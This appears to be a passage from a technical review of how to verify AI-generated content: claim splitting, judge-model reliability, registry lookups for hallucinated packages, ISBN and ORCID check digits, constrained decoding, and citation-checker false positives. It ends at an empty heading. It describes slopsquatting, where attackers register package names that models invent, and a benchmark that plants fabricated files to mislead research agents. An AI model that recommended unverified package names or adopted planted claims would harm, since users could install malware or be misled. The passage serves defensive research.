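If a new answer repeats the claim with probability *q* and otherwise conflicts with it, the expected score is 1 − *q*, whether or not the claim is true. Suppose a model learned the old 30-day deadline from a hundred court opinions and gives it 98% of the time. That false claim scores 0.02 and passes, while a true but obscure detail that the model recalls half the time scores 0.5 and looks suspicious. Asking the model a thousand times instead of twenty only makes the estimate of *q* more precise.

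Repeating the question is still useful when no source is available, because many invented details vary from one answer to the next. But it requires access to the model that wrote the answer, which a reader of a finished document may not have.

### Splitting that loses a condition

Splitting an answer into separate claims can make a true statement false by dropping a condition. Under the invented Tenancy Act, a landlord must return the deposit within 14 days unless the tenant owes rent. If the splitter produces "A landlord must return the deposit within 14 days", that claim is false for tenants who owe rent. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives a real example: "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." An earlier method extracted the claim that France has a population of 64.5 million and put the date and the exclusion in separate claims.

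A claim can also look complete when it isn't. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives an example in which John Smith, a guest on a podcast about electric vehicles, supports government regulation. The extracted claim, "John Smith supports government regulations", leaves out the electric vehicle context. A search might find that he opposes regulation of AI or healthcare, and the checker would then reject an accurate sentence.

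Metropolitansky and Larson tested the effect of missing context by restoring as much of it as possible to each claim and checking the claim again. With evidence from Google Search, the verdict changed for 11–13% of claims, depending on the splitting method. Some verdicts may have changed because searches with the longer wording returned different pages. Even when the verdict stays the same, it can be based on the wrong evidence. For example, "Miller has been described as an architect" was cut from a sentence about the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies, but a checker could accept a page about a man who designs buildings as support.

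The answer may leave out the exception. If it claims that the deposit will be refunded within 14 days and the search returns only the first sentence of section 12, the judge will accept the claim. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) uses the term "undercutter" for a passage that seems to support a claim until missing conditions or other context defeat it. Even a better judge can't catch the error unless the search also returns the next sentence, which contains the exception.

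Given these losses, it may be better to leave a claim whole when the evidence is already available. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-397B scored 86.2 on whole claims and between 81.1 and 85.9 with three splitting methods. This is partly because errors on the parts add up. If a four-part claim is rejected whenever any part is, a judge that wrongly rejects 5% of good parts will reject about 19% of good claims. In the MiniCheck experiments, splitting raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy by 0.3 points and doubled the cost. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), splitting made results worse for numerical claims because some of the sub-questions were about side issues.

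Splitting a claim also shows a reader which part of a sentence failed, and it can improve the search for evidence. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting clearly helped when each part came with its own evidence, but made no difference or hurt when every part received the same evidence as the whole. Without splitting, a judge can accept a claim because the evidence supports half of it, an error that recurs in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026).

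As a compromise, TriQua stores the French example as a core statement (France, has population of, 64.5 million) with two attached qualifiers, the year and the exclusion. The judge receives all three together but can mark any one of them wrong on its own.

### Claims that need several sources, and sources that are wrong

MiniCheck accepts a claim if at least one document supports all of it, so it rejects a claim that follows only from two documents together. The citation test that Onweller and colleagues used has the same limitation. Putting both documents in one prompt solves this if the search found both. The judge then needs to combine them without adding anything of its own, so the *CompareDR* instructions permit joint evidence but forbid the judge to infer missing premises.

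Training can improve this kind of reasoning. Seo and colleagues built claims from chains of linked Wikipedia articles and added them to the training set of a small checker, producing ClearCheck. The added claims raised the checker's score from 75.6 to 81.0 on Hover, a benchmark of claims that take several articles to check.

A checker can interpret its evidence correctly and still approve a false claim if the evidence is wrong. In an example from the FActScore study, the film *Kick* brought its director "various" debut awards according to Wikipedia's text, but a table on the site listed one. A checker that retrieved only the text would have approved the error.

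Machine-written pages could make such cases more common. If five websites publish answers from the same model that put the penalty at twice the deposit, a search will find five pages that agree. They are effectively one source, but the checker can't easily tell. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tests a similar danger by giving research agents fabricated files as well as access to public evidence. An agent fails if its report adopts a planted claim as its own conclusion, but not if it quotes the claim and rejects it. A checker that compared a failing report only with the fabricated files would pass the planted claims.

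### How well judges agree with people

Researchers grade judge models against human labels, but those labels are often disputable. Seo and colleagues assembled 1,749 claims from 14 benchmarks and selected 344 on which a model disagreed with the label and gave reasons that three automatic reviewers approved. Two people examined each one and concluded that the label was wrong in 117 cases, the claim or document was ambiguous in 159, and the model was wrong in 68. Their first-round agreement was 52.4%, a figure that applies only to hard cases because the procedure selected disputed items. The procedure would also have missed any mistake that the label and all the models shared.

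In one ambiguous case, an article and a claim referred to the football club Manchester United by different names, "Red Devils" and "United". Whether the article supports the claim depends on what outside knowledge the rater may use. Correcting the labels and removing ambiguous items moved MiniCheck from second place to fifth among nine models. *VERISCORE* (2024) attributes disagreements among its annotators to misreading, different interpretations of the wording, long claims and indirect evidence.

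The table gives recent comparisons between automatic judges and people.

| Study | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025 | Whether 80 extracted claims followed from the original text (GPT-4o) | Same verdict on 75 |
| *LLMpedia* (2026), March | Whether Wikipedia evidence supported 99 claims | Judge: 33 supported, 33 refuted, 33 undecided; experts: 37, 24, 38 |
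| Liu and colleagues, August 2026 | Overall scores for 157 biographies (five open models) | Correlation of 0.89–0.91 |
| *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), August | 100 biomedical outputs, many of them difficult | Low agreement among two students and two judge models |

Judges did well on short texts and general subjects, and the HalluHard judge's 87.9% on research claims fits that pattern. In the biomedical study, one of the two judge models rarely matched either student's verdict, so the result depended heavily on the choice of judge.

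A judge's averages also appear more accurate than its individual verdicts. In *LLMpedia*, the judge's mistakes largely canceled out, so its count of supported claims differed from the experts' by only four. The experts saw the judge's verdict before giving their own, which may have made them more likely to agree. A researcher can use a judge whose errors cancel out to compare two chatbots, but a doctor can't rely on it to check a single dose.

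### One fallible model checking another

Language models make things up, but defenders of claim checkers argue that they can still find errors in an answer. The judge only has to compare a sentence with a supplied text, while the writer had to recall the fact. In 2023, Min and colleagues tested ChatGPT as a judge with and without a supplied text. The table gives the share of claims it accepted.

| Biographies written by | Human annotators | ChatGPT, no evidence | ChatGPT, with Wikipedia passages |
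|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 82.1% | 47.6% |
| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 90.1% | 65.1% |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5% | 74.8% | 72.3% |

When ChatGPT had no evidence, it approved nine tenths of the claims in its own biographies. When it had passages to read, its score came within seven points of the human score. This strongly supports the reply, and newer models read better than ChatGPT did in 2023. Without passages, ChatGPT lacked the facts that would have exposed the errors. Favoritism was probably not its main problem, because it was at least as lenient towards InstructGPT as towards itself.

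Using a judge from another company helps only partly, because models from different companies can make the same mistakes. On the cleaned test of Seo and colleagues, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each scored about 85–86. If that score is roughly their accuracy and their mistakes were independent, they should have agreed on about 75% of items. They agreed on 85.3%, which implies that both were wrong on about 7% of items, rather than the 2% expected by chance. Each model would therefore have missed about half of the other's errors. Some of these shared errors may be mistakes that remain in the test's labels.

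Even people find it hard to compare technical claims with evidence. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from research reports in their own fields and hid test claims among them, most with a planted error. The specialists judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after they reviewed the verdicts and reasons of three successively stronger AI checkers. Wrong advice from a checker turned a correct human verdict into a wrong one in 2.8% of cases, while correct advice fixed a human mistake in 22.4%.

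## Looking up names and numbers in a registry

A judge model has to interpret evidence, and it sometimes misinterprets it. Checking whether a book, researcher or software package exists is a narrower task, and a program can often do it by consulting a list, without using a language model.

### From a name to a verdict

Suppose a model recommends an invented book, *Safe Code for Small Firms* (2025), and gives its ISBN (International Standard Book Number) as 978-1-939133-52-6. The number is real. It belongs to the proceedings of a 2025 computer security conference, which include *We Have a Package for You!* by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), a study of invented software packages. A lookup takes five steps:

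1. Extract the title, year and number from the answer.
2. Normalize them, here by removing the hyphens from the number and the capitals from the title.
3. Query the registry for the number.
4. Compare each field of the record with the answer.
5. Return a verdict.

The query succeeds and the year matches, but the title doesn't. A program that stopped at step 3 would have approved an imaginary book.

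The program normalizes names by the registry's own rules before comparing them. PyPI, the main registry of packages for the programming language Python, ignores capitals and treats hyphens, underscores and full stops as the same character. A program that compared the raw text would miss real packages whose names were written with different capitals or punctuation.

There are four possible verdicts:

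- **Found:** a record exists, and its fields agree with the answer.
- **Found but mismatched:** a record exists, but it describes something else.
- **Not found:** the registry responded and has no such entry.
- **Uncertain:** the registry did not respond, or several entries fit equally well.

A mismatch doesn't show which part of the answer is wrong. The book might be real and the number mistyped, so the program should also search by title. The comparison should allow for small differences, such as a missing subtitle. If it is too strict, it causes false alarms, which are a serious problem in checks of scholarly references.

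### Check digits

Some identifiers contain a digit that a program can test without any registry. In a 13-digit ISBN, the last digit is chosen to make this sum a multiple of 10:

(sum of digits in odd positions) + 3 × (sum of digits in even positions)

For the first twelve digits of 978-1-939133-52-6, the calculation is

(9 + 8 + 9 + 9 + 3 + 5) + 3 × (7 + 1 + 3 + 1 + 3 + 2) = 43 + 51 = 94

The check digit must therefore be 6, which brings the total to 100. If a typist enters 62 instead of 52 near the end, the total is 101 and the number fails. The test catches every error in a single digit and most swaps of neighboring digits, but it misses swaps where the two digits differ by 5, such as 1 and 6.

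ORCID, a registry of researchers, gives each person a 16-character identifier and uses a different rule to compute the last character, the check character. Starting from zero, a program adds each of the first 15 digits in turn, doubling the total after each addition. It divides the result by 11, subtracts the remainder from 12, and divides by 11 again. The new remainder is the check character, with 10 written as X. This rule catches every swap of neighboring digits.

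A number that fails either test contains an error, but one that passes may still be invented, since about one in ten random 13-digit numbers passes the ISBN test and one in eleven random identifiers passes ORCID's. A real number copied from another book always passes. The check digit can't show whether a publisher ever issued the number, or for which title. Even a genuine ORCID record doesn't prove that a person exists. The identifier 0000-0002-1825-0097 belongs to Josiah Carberry, a fictional professor whose record serves as a demonstration.

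### Invented software packages

Software packages are the best-measured case of invented names. A package is ready-made code that programmers add to their programs by typing its name in an install command. Python programmers get most packages from PyPI, and JavaScript programmers from npm. Both registries publish their package names, so researchers can check very large numbers of names automatically.

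In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models and compared the package names the models gave with copies of the PyPI and npm lists from January 2024. Half of the programming questions came from the website Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. Code alone doesn't reliably show which packages it needs, so they collected names from install commands and also asked each model which packages its code required and which it would use for the task.

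Of 2.23 million package names, 19.7% were missing from the relevant list, and these included 205,474 different invented names. The average rate of missing names was 5.2% for the commercial models (all versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) and 21.7% for the open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%.

Spracklen and colleagues took 500 questions that had produced an invented name and asked each one ten more times. The name came back every time in 43% of cases and never in 39%. Checking by repetition, as SelfCheckGPT does, would therefore miss many invented names, but a registry lookup works equally well whether or not the name recurs.

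In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) asked five newer models the same questions in April 2026 and checked the names against the live registries in November.

| Model | Package mentions that were invented | Answers with an invented name |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
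| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention but the lowest per answer, because it gave no usable code for 31.5% of the questions. DeepSeek V3.2 is an open model, so the large gap between open and commercial models has closed, at least among the leading ones. It is harder to tell whether commercial models have improved since 2024, because Churilov collected names only from install commands and import statements, and removed several kinds of false alarm that the earlier study may have counted.

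In 2024, 81% of the invented package names each came from only one model. But all five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 names, 54 of which were one character away from a real package. So a second model's agreement is weak evidence that a package exists.

Models can also invent package names more often when a question mentions a fabricated package. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) tested eight small open models on such questions in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*. The share of invented names rose by as much as 45 percentage points and reached 81–95% for the language Ruby.

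### What "not found" assumes

Failing to find an entry in a registry proves that it does not exist only if the registry is complete. An official list of diagnosis codes is complete by definition, but no single free database holds every court decision. Software registries are unusually thorough but still lack a lot of real software.

A copied list of packages lacks any released after the copy was made. Churilov's earlier versions relied on copies from 2025. When he checked 2,464 supposedly invented names against the live registries, he found that 161 belonged to packages that already existed when the models named them.

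A name can be missing from a registry and still be real. Of the 76,489 different Python names that Spracklen and colleagues counted as invented, 8.7% were JavaScript packages. A PyPI lookup correctly fails for these names, since a Python programmer can't install them, but the models had not made them up. Python's standard library modules, such as "math" and "json", are in no registry because they come with the language. Djire and colleagues found that counting these modules as inventions inflated the rates of invented Python names by up to 9.4 percentage points. Churilov found no such modules among his candidates, so the size of this error depends on how a study collects names.

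Companies also keep packages on private servers. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes one test project that needs a package requiring a login and another that needs a package available only with a vendor's development kit. A public registry would have no record of any of these packages.

Finally, a package can have several names. Programmers install "Pillow" but import it as "PIL", and they install "scikit-image" but import it as "skimage". The project once called "haystack" is now "haystack-ai". In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a detector flagged 179 package names as hallucinated, but half of them existed on PyPI. The most common was "pil", with 36 flags. "import PIL" is correct, but "pip install pil" names the wrong package. The lookup therefore has to distinguish import names from install names.

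Churilov revised his procedure to make "not found" results more reliable. He queried each registry by two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and counted a name as absent only if all four results were "not found". He counted server errors, timeouts and conflicting results as unknown. He also excluded import names that a published table matched to real packages. These corrections lowered every model's rate by about a fifth, because about one in five of the original flags had been false or impossible to confirm. Import names were the largest single cause of the drop. Some false flags probably remain, because the table covers only about 1,157 common import names.

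A program should treat "not found" as a reason to try other names and registries before it deletes anything.

### When someone registers an invented name

A package name that is missing from a registry today may be registered later. Anyone with an email address can register an unclaimed name on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first uploads. An attacker can ask a popular model programming questions, collect the invented package names that recur in its answers, and upload malicious code under those names. The next programmer who follows the same suggestion will install that code. This attack is called "slopsquatting", a term that came out of an April 2025 conversation recounted in *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025).

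The security researcher Bar Lanyado had already tried a harmless version. Models kept suggesting the nonexistent package "huggingface-cli", so Lanyado registered it. According to *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months. Download counts include automated copying, so the number of people misled may be much lower.

Such registrations are still uncommon. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 names that Churilov's models had invented (1.1%), and at least one contained malware. He did not inspect most of the others, and researchers may have registered some as a precaution. His models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

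For those 25 names, a lookup would have returned "not found" in April and "found" in November. The later result is more dangerous because the install command now works. Comparing the package's creation date with the date of the answer catches these cases. This check fails if the attacker registered the name before the answer was written, perhaps after seeing an older model suggest it. A programmer then has to judge the package itself, but Spracklen and colleagues warn in *Package Hallucinations* (2025) that attackers can also fake its documentation and project page.

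The same risk exists wherever anyone can claim an unused name, as with web addresses. It is much smaller for court decisions, because only courts can issue them.

### Letting a model write only registered names

Another approach uses the registry while the model is writing, so the model can't produce an unlisted name. *Autoregressive Entity Retrieval* (De Cao, Izacard and colleagues, 2020) introduces one such system, GENRE, which writes the title of the Wikipedia article a phrase refers to.

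GENRE stores all the valid titles in a prefix tree, in which titles with the same beginning share a branch. At each step, the program finds the current position in the tree and blocks every token that doesn't continue a valid title. In the usual form of the method, which Xu and Bouyarmane (2026) set out in *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets*, the program then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1:

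new probability of an allowed token = its old probability ÷ total old probability of all allowed tokens

The tree for about 6 million Wikipedia titles took up roughly 600 megabytes. On six tests of matching phrases to articles, GENRE's average score was 79.6 without the restriction and 85.1 with it. Supplying a short list of candidates for each phrase raised the average to 88.8.

The cost appears when the right answer isn't in the registry. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Learn to Not Link*, give the example of a 1996 news report from Brussels by the journalist Peter Blackburn. Wikipedia had articles on a bishop, a member of parliament and a badminton player of that name, but none on the journalist. Suppose a model has written "Peter Blackburn (" and assigns these invented probabilities to the next word:

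| Next word | Before restriction | In the registry? | After restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| journalist | 0.90 | No | 0 |
| MP | 0.06 | Yes | 0.60 |
| bishop | 0.03 | Yes | 0.30 |
| badminton | 0.01 | Yes | 0.10 |

The model's most likely answer is now the MP, who died in 1870. The restricted model writes a title that passes the lookup, whereas an unrestricted model's title would have failed and alerted someone. The program could still give that warning by recording that it had blocked options that held 90% of the probability.

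A better remedy is to let the system answer "none of these". The survey *Neural Entity Linking* (2020) describes several ways to do this, including a special "none" entry and a minimum score for any match. Zhu and colleagues had a model score each candidate and answer "none" if no score reached 0.5. Their best version was right on 89% of phrases with no matching article and 87% of those with one.

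*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied the restriction using a list of 706,618 PyPI names. It takes effect only after the words "pip install", so the rest of the answer is unchanged. In five small models, the rate of invented names in these commands fell to zero from a range of 3.3% to 8.4%, and answers took at most 0.6 seconds longer on average. A correct and complete list guarantees zero, so the experiment mainly shows that the method is fast enough to use. It doesn't show that the models chose suitable packages, and a malicious package on the list would pass.

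Choosing one token at a time can also commit the model to a wrong name. The PyPI package for Google's Protocol Buffers is called "protobuf", but a model may suggest "google-protobuf". Once it has written "google-", it can finish only with a real name that starts that way, so it can no longer produce "protobuf". GENRE reduces this problem by developing several possible titles at once, typically ten, and comparing their overall probabilities.

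### What a matching record establishes

If every field matches, the thing exists and the answer has identified it correctly. Some registries also record its status. When npm removes a malicious package, it may leave a placeholder under the same name, and 13 of the names in Churilov's study led to such placeholders. A simple query returns them as found, so the program has to read the rest of the record. A developer who restricts a model's output to a list can instead leave unwanted entries off it, as *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) describes for items that are too old to recommend.

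A registry record rarely shows whether the item suits the user's purpose. A model can avoid inventing packages by recommending none, or by always recommending the same famous one. Djire and colleagues therefore also measured usefulness. For each task, they selected the real packages whose descriptions were closest to what the task needed, and gave credit only for those packages. A similar description is only a rough guide to usefulness, but a lookup alone would give a useless real package the same score as the right one.

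The record also doesn't show whether a source supports a claim. If a model cited *Marlow*, a real opinion about a leaking roof, for a rule on deposits, a lookup would still return "found".

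## Checking scholarly references, where false alarms decide what works

No single list covers every article, book chapter, thesis and report that a researcher may cite. Large indexes such as Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar each lack works that the others contain. Failing to find a paper is therefore weaker evidence that it was invented than failing to find a software package. Invented references are also rare, so a checker can easily flag more genuine references than fake ones.

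### How many references are invented

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated the total without deciding which individual references were fake. They collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers, most of them preprints (papers posted before peer review) on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN. The rest were a 10% sample of recent articles in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journals. They then searched for each title:

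1. A program looked for the title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and matched 95.1% of the references.
2. A small language model removed items that were not academic references, which left 2.33% unmatched.
3. The researchers extracted the remaining titles more carefully and searched again, which left 1.54%.
4. They looked for the rest on Google Scholar.

Some references failed this search even before ChatGPT existed, because a program had garbled the title or no database listed the work. Zhao and colleagues treated that earlier failure rate as the ordinary error of their method and counted only the excess. In simplified form:

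invented references ≈ all references × (unmatched rate now − unmatched rate before language models)

The subtraction removes false alarms from the total, provided that the ordinary error rate has stayed the same.

By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts mainly social science and law. The four collections gained about 12,700 invented references that month. Extending the trend to December gives an estimate of 146,932 for all of 2025. That total is only a rough estimate, because nearly two thirds of the August count comes from PubMed Central, where the researchers sampled one paper in ten.

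Existing checks stopped few of these references. arXiv's moderators rejected many of the worst manuscripts, but Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent citations passed moderation. For 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references, they also checked the published journal versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained.

The method can miss a fake reference that several authors repeat. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers cited it, even without a record of the work itself. They found a growing number of entries that are on Google Scholar only because other papers cite them. A later audit that used the same rule would accept more of these fakes each year.

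In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) compare this estimate with an audit of biomedical papers that Maxim Topaz and colleagues published in *The Lancet*. The Lancet audit found 4,046 fabricated references among 97.1 million, or about 1 in 24,000, while the PubMed Central rate from Zhao and colleagues is about 1 in 370. The gap is partly because the Lancet audit began in January 2023, when invented references were rarer, and covered only references with a DOI or PubMed number, which an invented reference may lack. The two studies agree much better on the trend. In the Lancet audit, the share of papers with a fabricated reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 277 in early 2026.

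### HALLMARK: fourteen kinds of wrong reference

An editor can't just subtract false alarms from a total, because each flag concerns a particular author's paper. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tests how well programs judge individual references. The benchmark has 2,526 references in BibTeX, a format with separate fields for title, authors, venue and so on. Of these, 1,036 are genuine, mostly from five machine learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. The others each contain one of 14 types of error, which the researchers grouped by how much work it takes a person to find them.

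| Effort | Types of error |
|---|---|
| Easy | DOI that leads nowhere; invented venue; placeholder authors such as "John Doe"; year in the future |
| Medium | Real authors with an invented title; real paper with the wrong venue; real title with the wrong authors; preprint cited as a conference paper; real DOI with invented details; details merged from several papers; author list with names missing |
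| Hard | Title wrong by a word or two; realistic but wholly invented reference; preprint with the wrong venue and year |

The researchers made most of the errors by altering real references, and kept the error types roughly balanced. Fake references in published papers are less varied. Kim and colleagues sorted 72 documented cases and found that 40 were wholly invented.

Thirteen independent checkers assessed 1,119 of the entries. Twelve were language models answering from memory, and the other was a program that only tested whether the DOI worked. The false positive rate (the share of genuine references wrongly flagged) ranged from 4.3% for the DOI program to 70.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

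### From error rates to the precision of flags

The precision of flags follows from Bayes' rule. Let *b* be the base rate of fakes, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate. Among *N* references, *bN* are fake, and the checker flags *d* × *bN* of them. The other (1 − *b*)*N* are genuine, and it flags *f* × (1 − *b*)*N* of those. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives

precision = *db* ÷ (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*))

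In a set of 10,000 references with a base rate of 2%, 200 are fake and 9,800 are genuine. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a detection rate of 0.476 and a false positive rate of 0.050, so it would flag 95 fakes and 490 genuine references, for a precision of 16%. The best system in the study, which works in two stages, had a detection rate of 0.990 and a false positive rate of 0.037. It would flag 198 fakes and 363 genuine references, for a precision of 35%.

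A second form of the rule shows why false alarms matter so much:

correct flags ÷ false alarms = (*b* ÷ (1 − *b*)) × (*d* ÷ *f*)

At a base rate of 2%, the first factor is 1/49, so for half of its flags to be correct, a checker needs a detection rate 49 times its false positive rate. Since the detection rate can't exceed 1, the false positive rate can be at most about 2%. Improving detection from 0.9 to 1.0 raises the ratio of correct flags to false alarms by only a ninth, while halving the false positive rate doubles it.

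| Checker | Detection rate | False positive rate | Precision at a 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI test only | 0.218 | 0.043 | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.476 | 0.050 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.906 | 0.154 | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.916 | 0.161 | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.767 | 0.228 | 6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.837 | 0.411 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.911 | 0.702 | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 with database access | 0.967 | 0.478 | 4% |
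| bibtex-updater | 0.820 | 0.051 | 25% |
| Two-stage system (bibtex-updater, then Sonnet 4.6) | 0.990 | 0.037 | 35% |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume a high base rate of 2%, which is close to Zhao and colleagues' estimate for SSRN but about five times their estimate for arXiv. At arXiv's 0.39%, the precision of the two-stage system falls to about 9%. False alarms are also more likely in papers with long reference lists. If they are independent, a false positive rate of 3.7% means that at least one genuine reference is wrongly flagged in 78% of papers with 40 genuine references.

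The systems in the last two rows also have an unfair advantage. One of the HALLMARK researchers wrote bibtex-updater, a program that compares references with database records, and its development overlapped with the benchmark's design. Kim and colleagues therefore leave both out of their ranking and present the results as an upper bound. On a second set of 831 entries, the two-stage system's false positive rate was 5.8%, which lowers its precision to 26%.

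HALLMARK probably makes every checker that uses databases look better than it is. Each genuine reference had to appear in at least two databases to enter the benchmark, so it contains few of the genuine but unlisted works that cause trouble in practice. Bibtex-updater couldn't reach a verdict on 71% of genuine biomedical references. Adding the second stage settled all of those cases but gave a false positive rate of 18.9%.

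A published false positive rate may also change over time or with the wording of the instructions. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7.2% of the genuine references in May 2026 and 15.4% in September, with the same model name, instructions and settings. On a sample of 150 entries, shortening the instructions cut GPT-5.1's false positive rate from 58.0% to 21.2%. The wording hardly affected the ranking of models, so the benchmark is more useful for choosing a model than for predicting how many false alarms to expect.

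### When one database has no record

When GPT-5.1 had database access instead of judging references from memory, its detection rate rose, but its false positive rate also rose, from 0.411 to 0.478. Claude Sonnet 4.6's false positive rate rose much more, from 0.127 to 0.431, when it could call bibtex-updater as a tool. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one lookup found nothing.

To isolate this effect, Kim and colleagues removed the model and used a simple program to search Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv for each title. They then applied three rules to the same results.

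| Rule | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if any database has no match | 0.835 | 0.729 |
| Flag if fewer than half have a match | 0.417 | 0.201 |
| Flag only if none has a match | 0.251 | 0.049 |

Simple probability explains most of the difference. If each database independently lacks 35% of genuine papers, the chance that at least one of three lacks a given paper is 1 − 0.65³, or 73%. The chance that all three lack it is 0.35³, or 4%. Both are close to the measured rates.

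Requiring all three to fail misses three quarters of the errors, because a real title with the wrong authors or venue still produces a match. The program bibtex-updater therefore also flags references whose details contradict the record it finds. Together, the two checks detected 82% of errors with a false positive rate of 5.1%.

In the two-stage system, bibtex-updater decided 882 of the 1,119 entries and passed the 237 uncertain ones to a model, which left the model far fewer genuine references to flag by mistake. Kim and colleagues counted a reference as fake if neither stage could resolve it. This worked well on HALLMARK, where nearly all the unresolved entries were fake, but it would be risky for a history paper that cites unindexed books.

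Failed connections also cause false alarms if a checker treats them as "not found" instead of "uncertain". During the study, Semantic Scholar rejected the researchers' access key, and OpenAlex had started requiring one.

### References newer than the model

Language models also wrongly flag genuine papers that appeared after their training data ended. On a separate set of recent references, GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September 2024, flagged 56.2% of genuine papers from 2024 and 99.3% of those from 2025. GPT-5.4, whose data ended in August 2025, flagged 28.0% and 56.8%. When Kim and colleagues gave 11 models genuine biomedical references dated 2026, each model flagged at least 94% of them. In 89% of these false alarms, the models gave the date as the reason, as in "2026 is in the future".

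Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly avoided this problem on the 2024–2025 papers, with false positive rates of 7.3% and 12.0%. Many of those papers may have been in their training data. But Opus 4.7 accepted 84% of genuine recent papers it could not recall, which suggests that it is also less likely to reject unfamiliar papers.

The researchers then reminded the models that their knowledge had a cutoff and told them to answer "uncertain" when they could not recall a paper. GPT-5.1 stopped raising false alarms on recent papers, but only by abstaining on 94% of them, and it also abstained on 53% of older ones. The reminder worked better for Sonnet 4.6, which abstained on 49% of recent references and 9% of older ones. Its false positive rate on the recent references it did judge fell from 18.6% to 9.7%.

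A search doesn't fully solve the problem, since Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar can take weeks or months to add a new preprint. Conference submissions often cite work from the past few months, and these references, which most need checking, are among the hardest to verify.

### Three other tests of checkers

Database access helped more in a system that used it differently. *CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) finds the closest real publication and then asks a model to compare it with the reference, scoring the match from 0 to 10. A score of 7.25 or more means an exact match, a score below 1.25 means a major error (no matching work exists), and anything between means a minor error in the details of a real work. A second model call reviews suspicious cases, such as a real arXiv link attached to an unrelated title.

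The system labeled 88.9% of 792 physics references correctly. The best general model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with web search and worked examples, labeled 83.2% correctly. Web search raised the scores of all three models tested. Without worked examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash improved most, with its macro F1 rising from 55.1 to 78.3. These results are consistent with HALLMARK, because a checker can get better at sorting references overall and still flag too many genuine ones. Nearly two thirds of the physics references contained errors that a language model had introduced, so this accuracy is weak evidence of how the system would perform on a real bibliography, where almost every reference is genuine.

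*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested the same checkers on two sets of references, one with 3,586 genuine references and 2,500 generated fakes, and the other with 2,889 genuine references and 467 faulty ones from real manuscripts. The table gives the share of genuine references that each checker flagged.

| Checker | Set with generated fakes | Set from real manuscripts |
|---|---|---|
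| GPT-5.2 | 0.0% | 47.7% |
| GPTZero (commercial) | 17.4% | 47.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.8% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.2% | 14.3% |
| CiteAudit's own system | 3.8% | 5.2% |

A buyer who tested GPT-5.2 only on the first set would have expected no false alarms. Shi and colleagues argue that their generated set is realistic because GPTZero caught 72% of the fakes in both sets, but that comparison leaves out the genuine references, on which false alarms depend. Their own system did well on both sets. At a 2% base rate, its results on real manuscripts imply a precision of about 27%, similar to that of the two-stage system on its second set. The agreement between these separately built systems makes the HALLMARK upper bound more believable, although Shi and colleagues also designed both their system and its test.

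Badalova and Mayr, of the German social science institute GESIS, tested five free tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found problems in 33.

| Tool | Problem references flagged (of 33) | Genuine references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

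Every tool flagged more than a quarter of the genuine references. HalRef flagged genuine references slightly more often than faulty ones, so its flags were useless on this set, though its designers built it for papers in one conference's format. The samples were small, and most of the references came from a single document. The tools probably did poorly partly because they often had to extract references from PDF files, where a program can easily cut a title short or merge two entries. HALLMARK avoids this source of error by supplying every title and author in a separate field.

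### Finding the papers most worth checking

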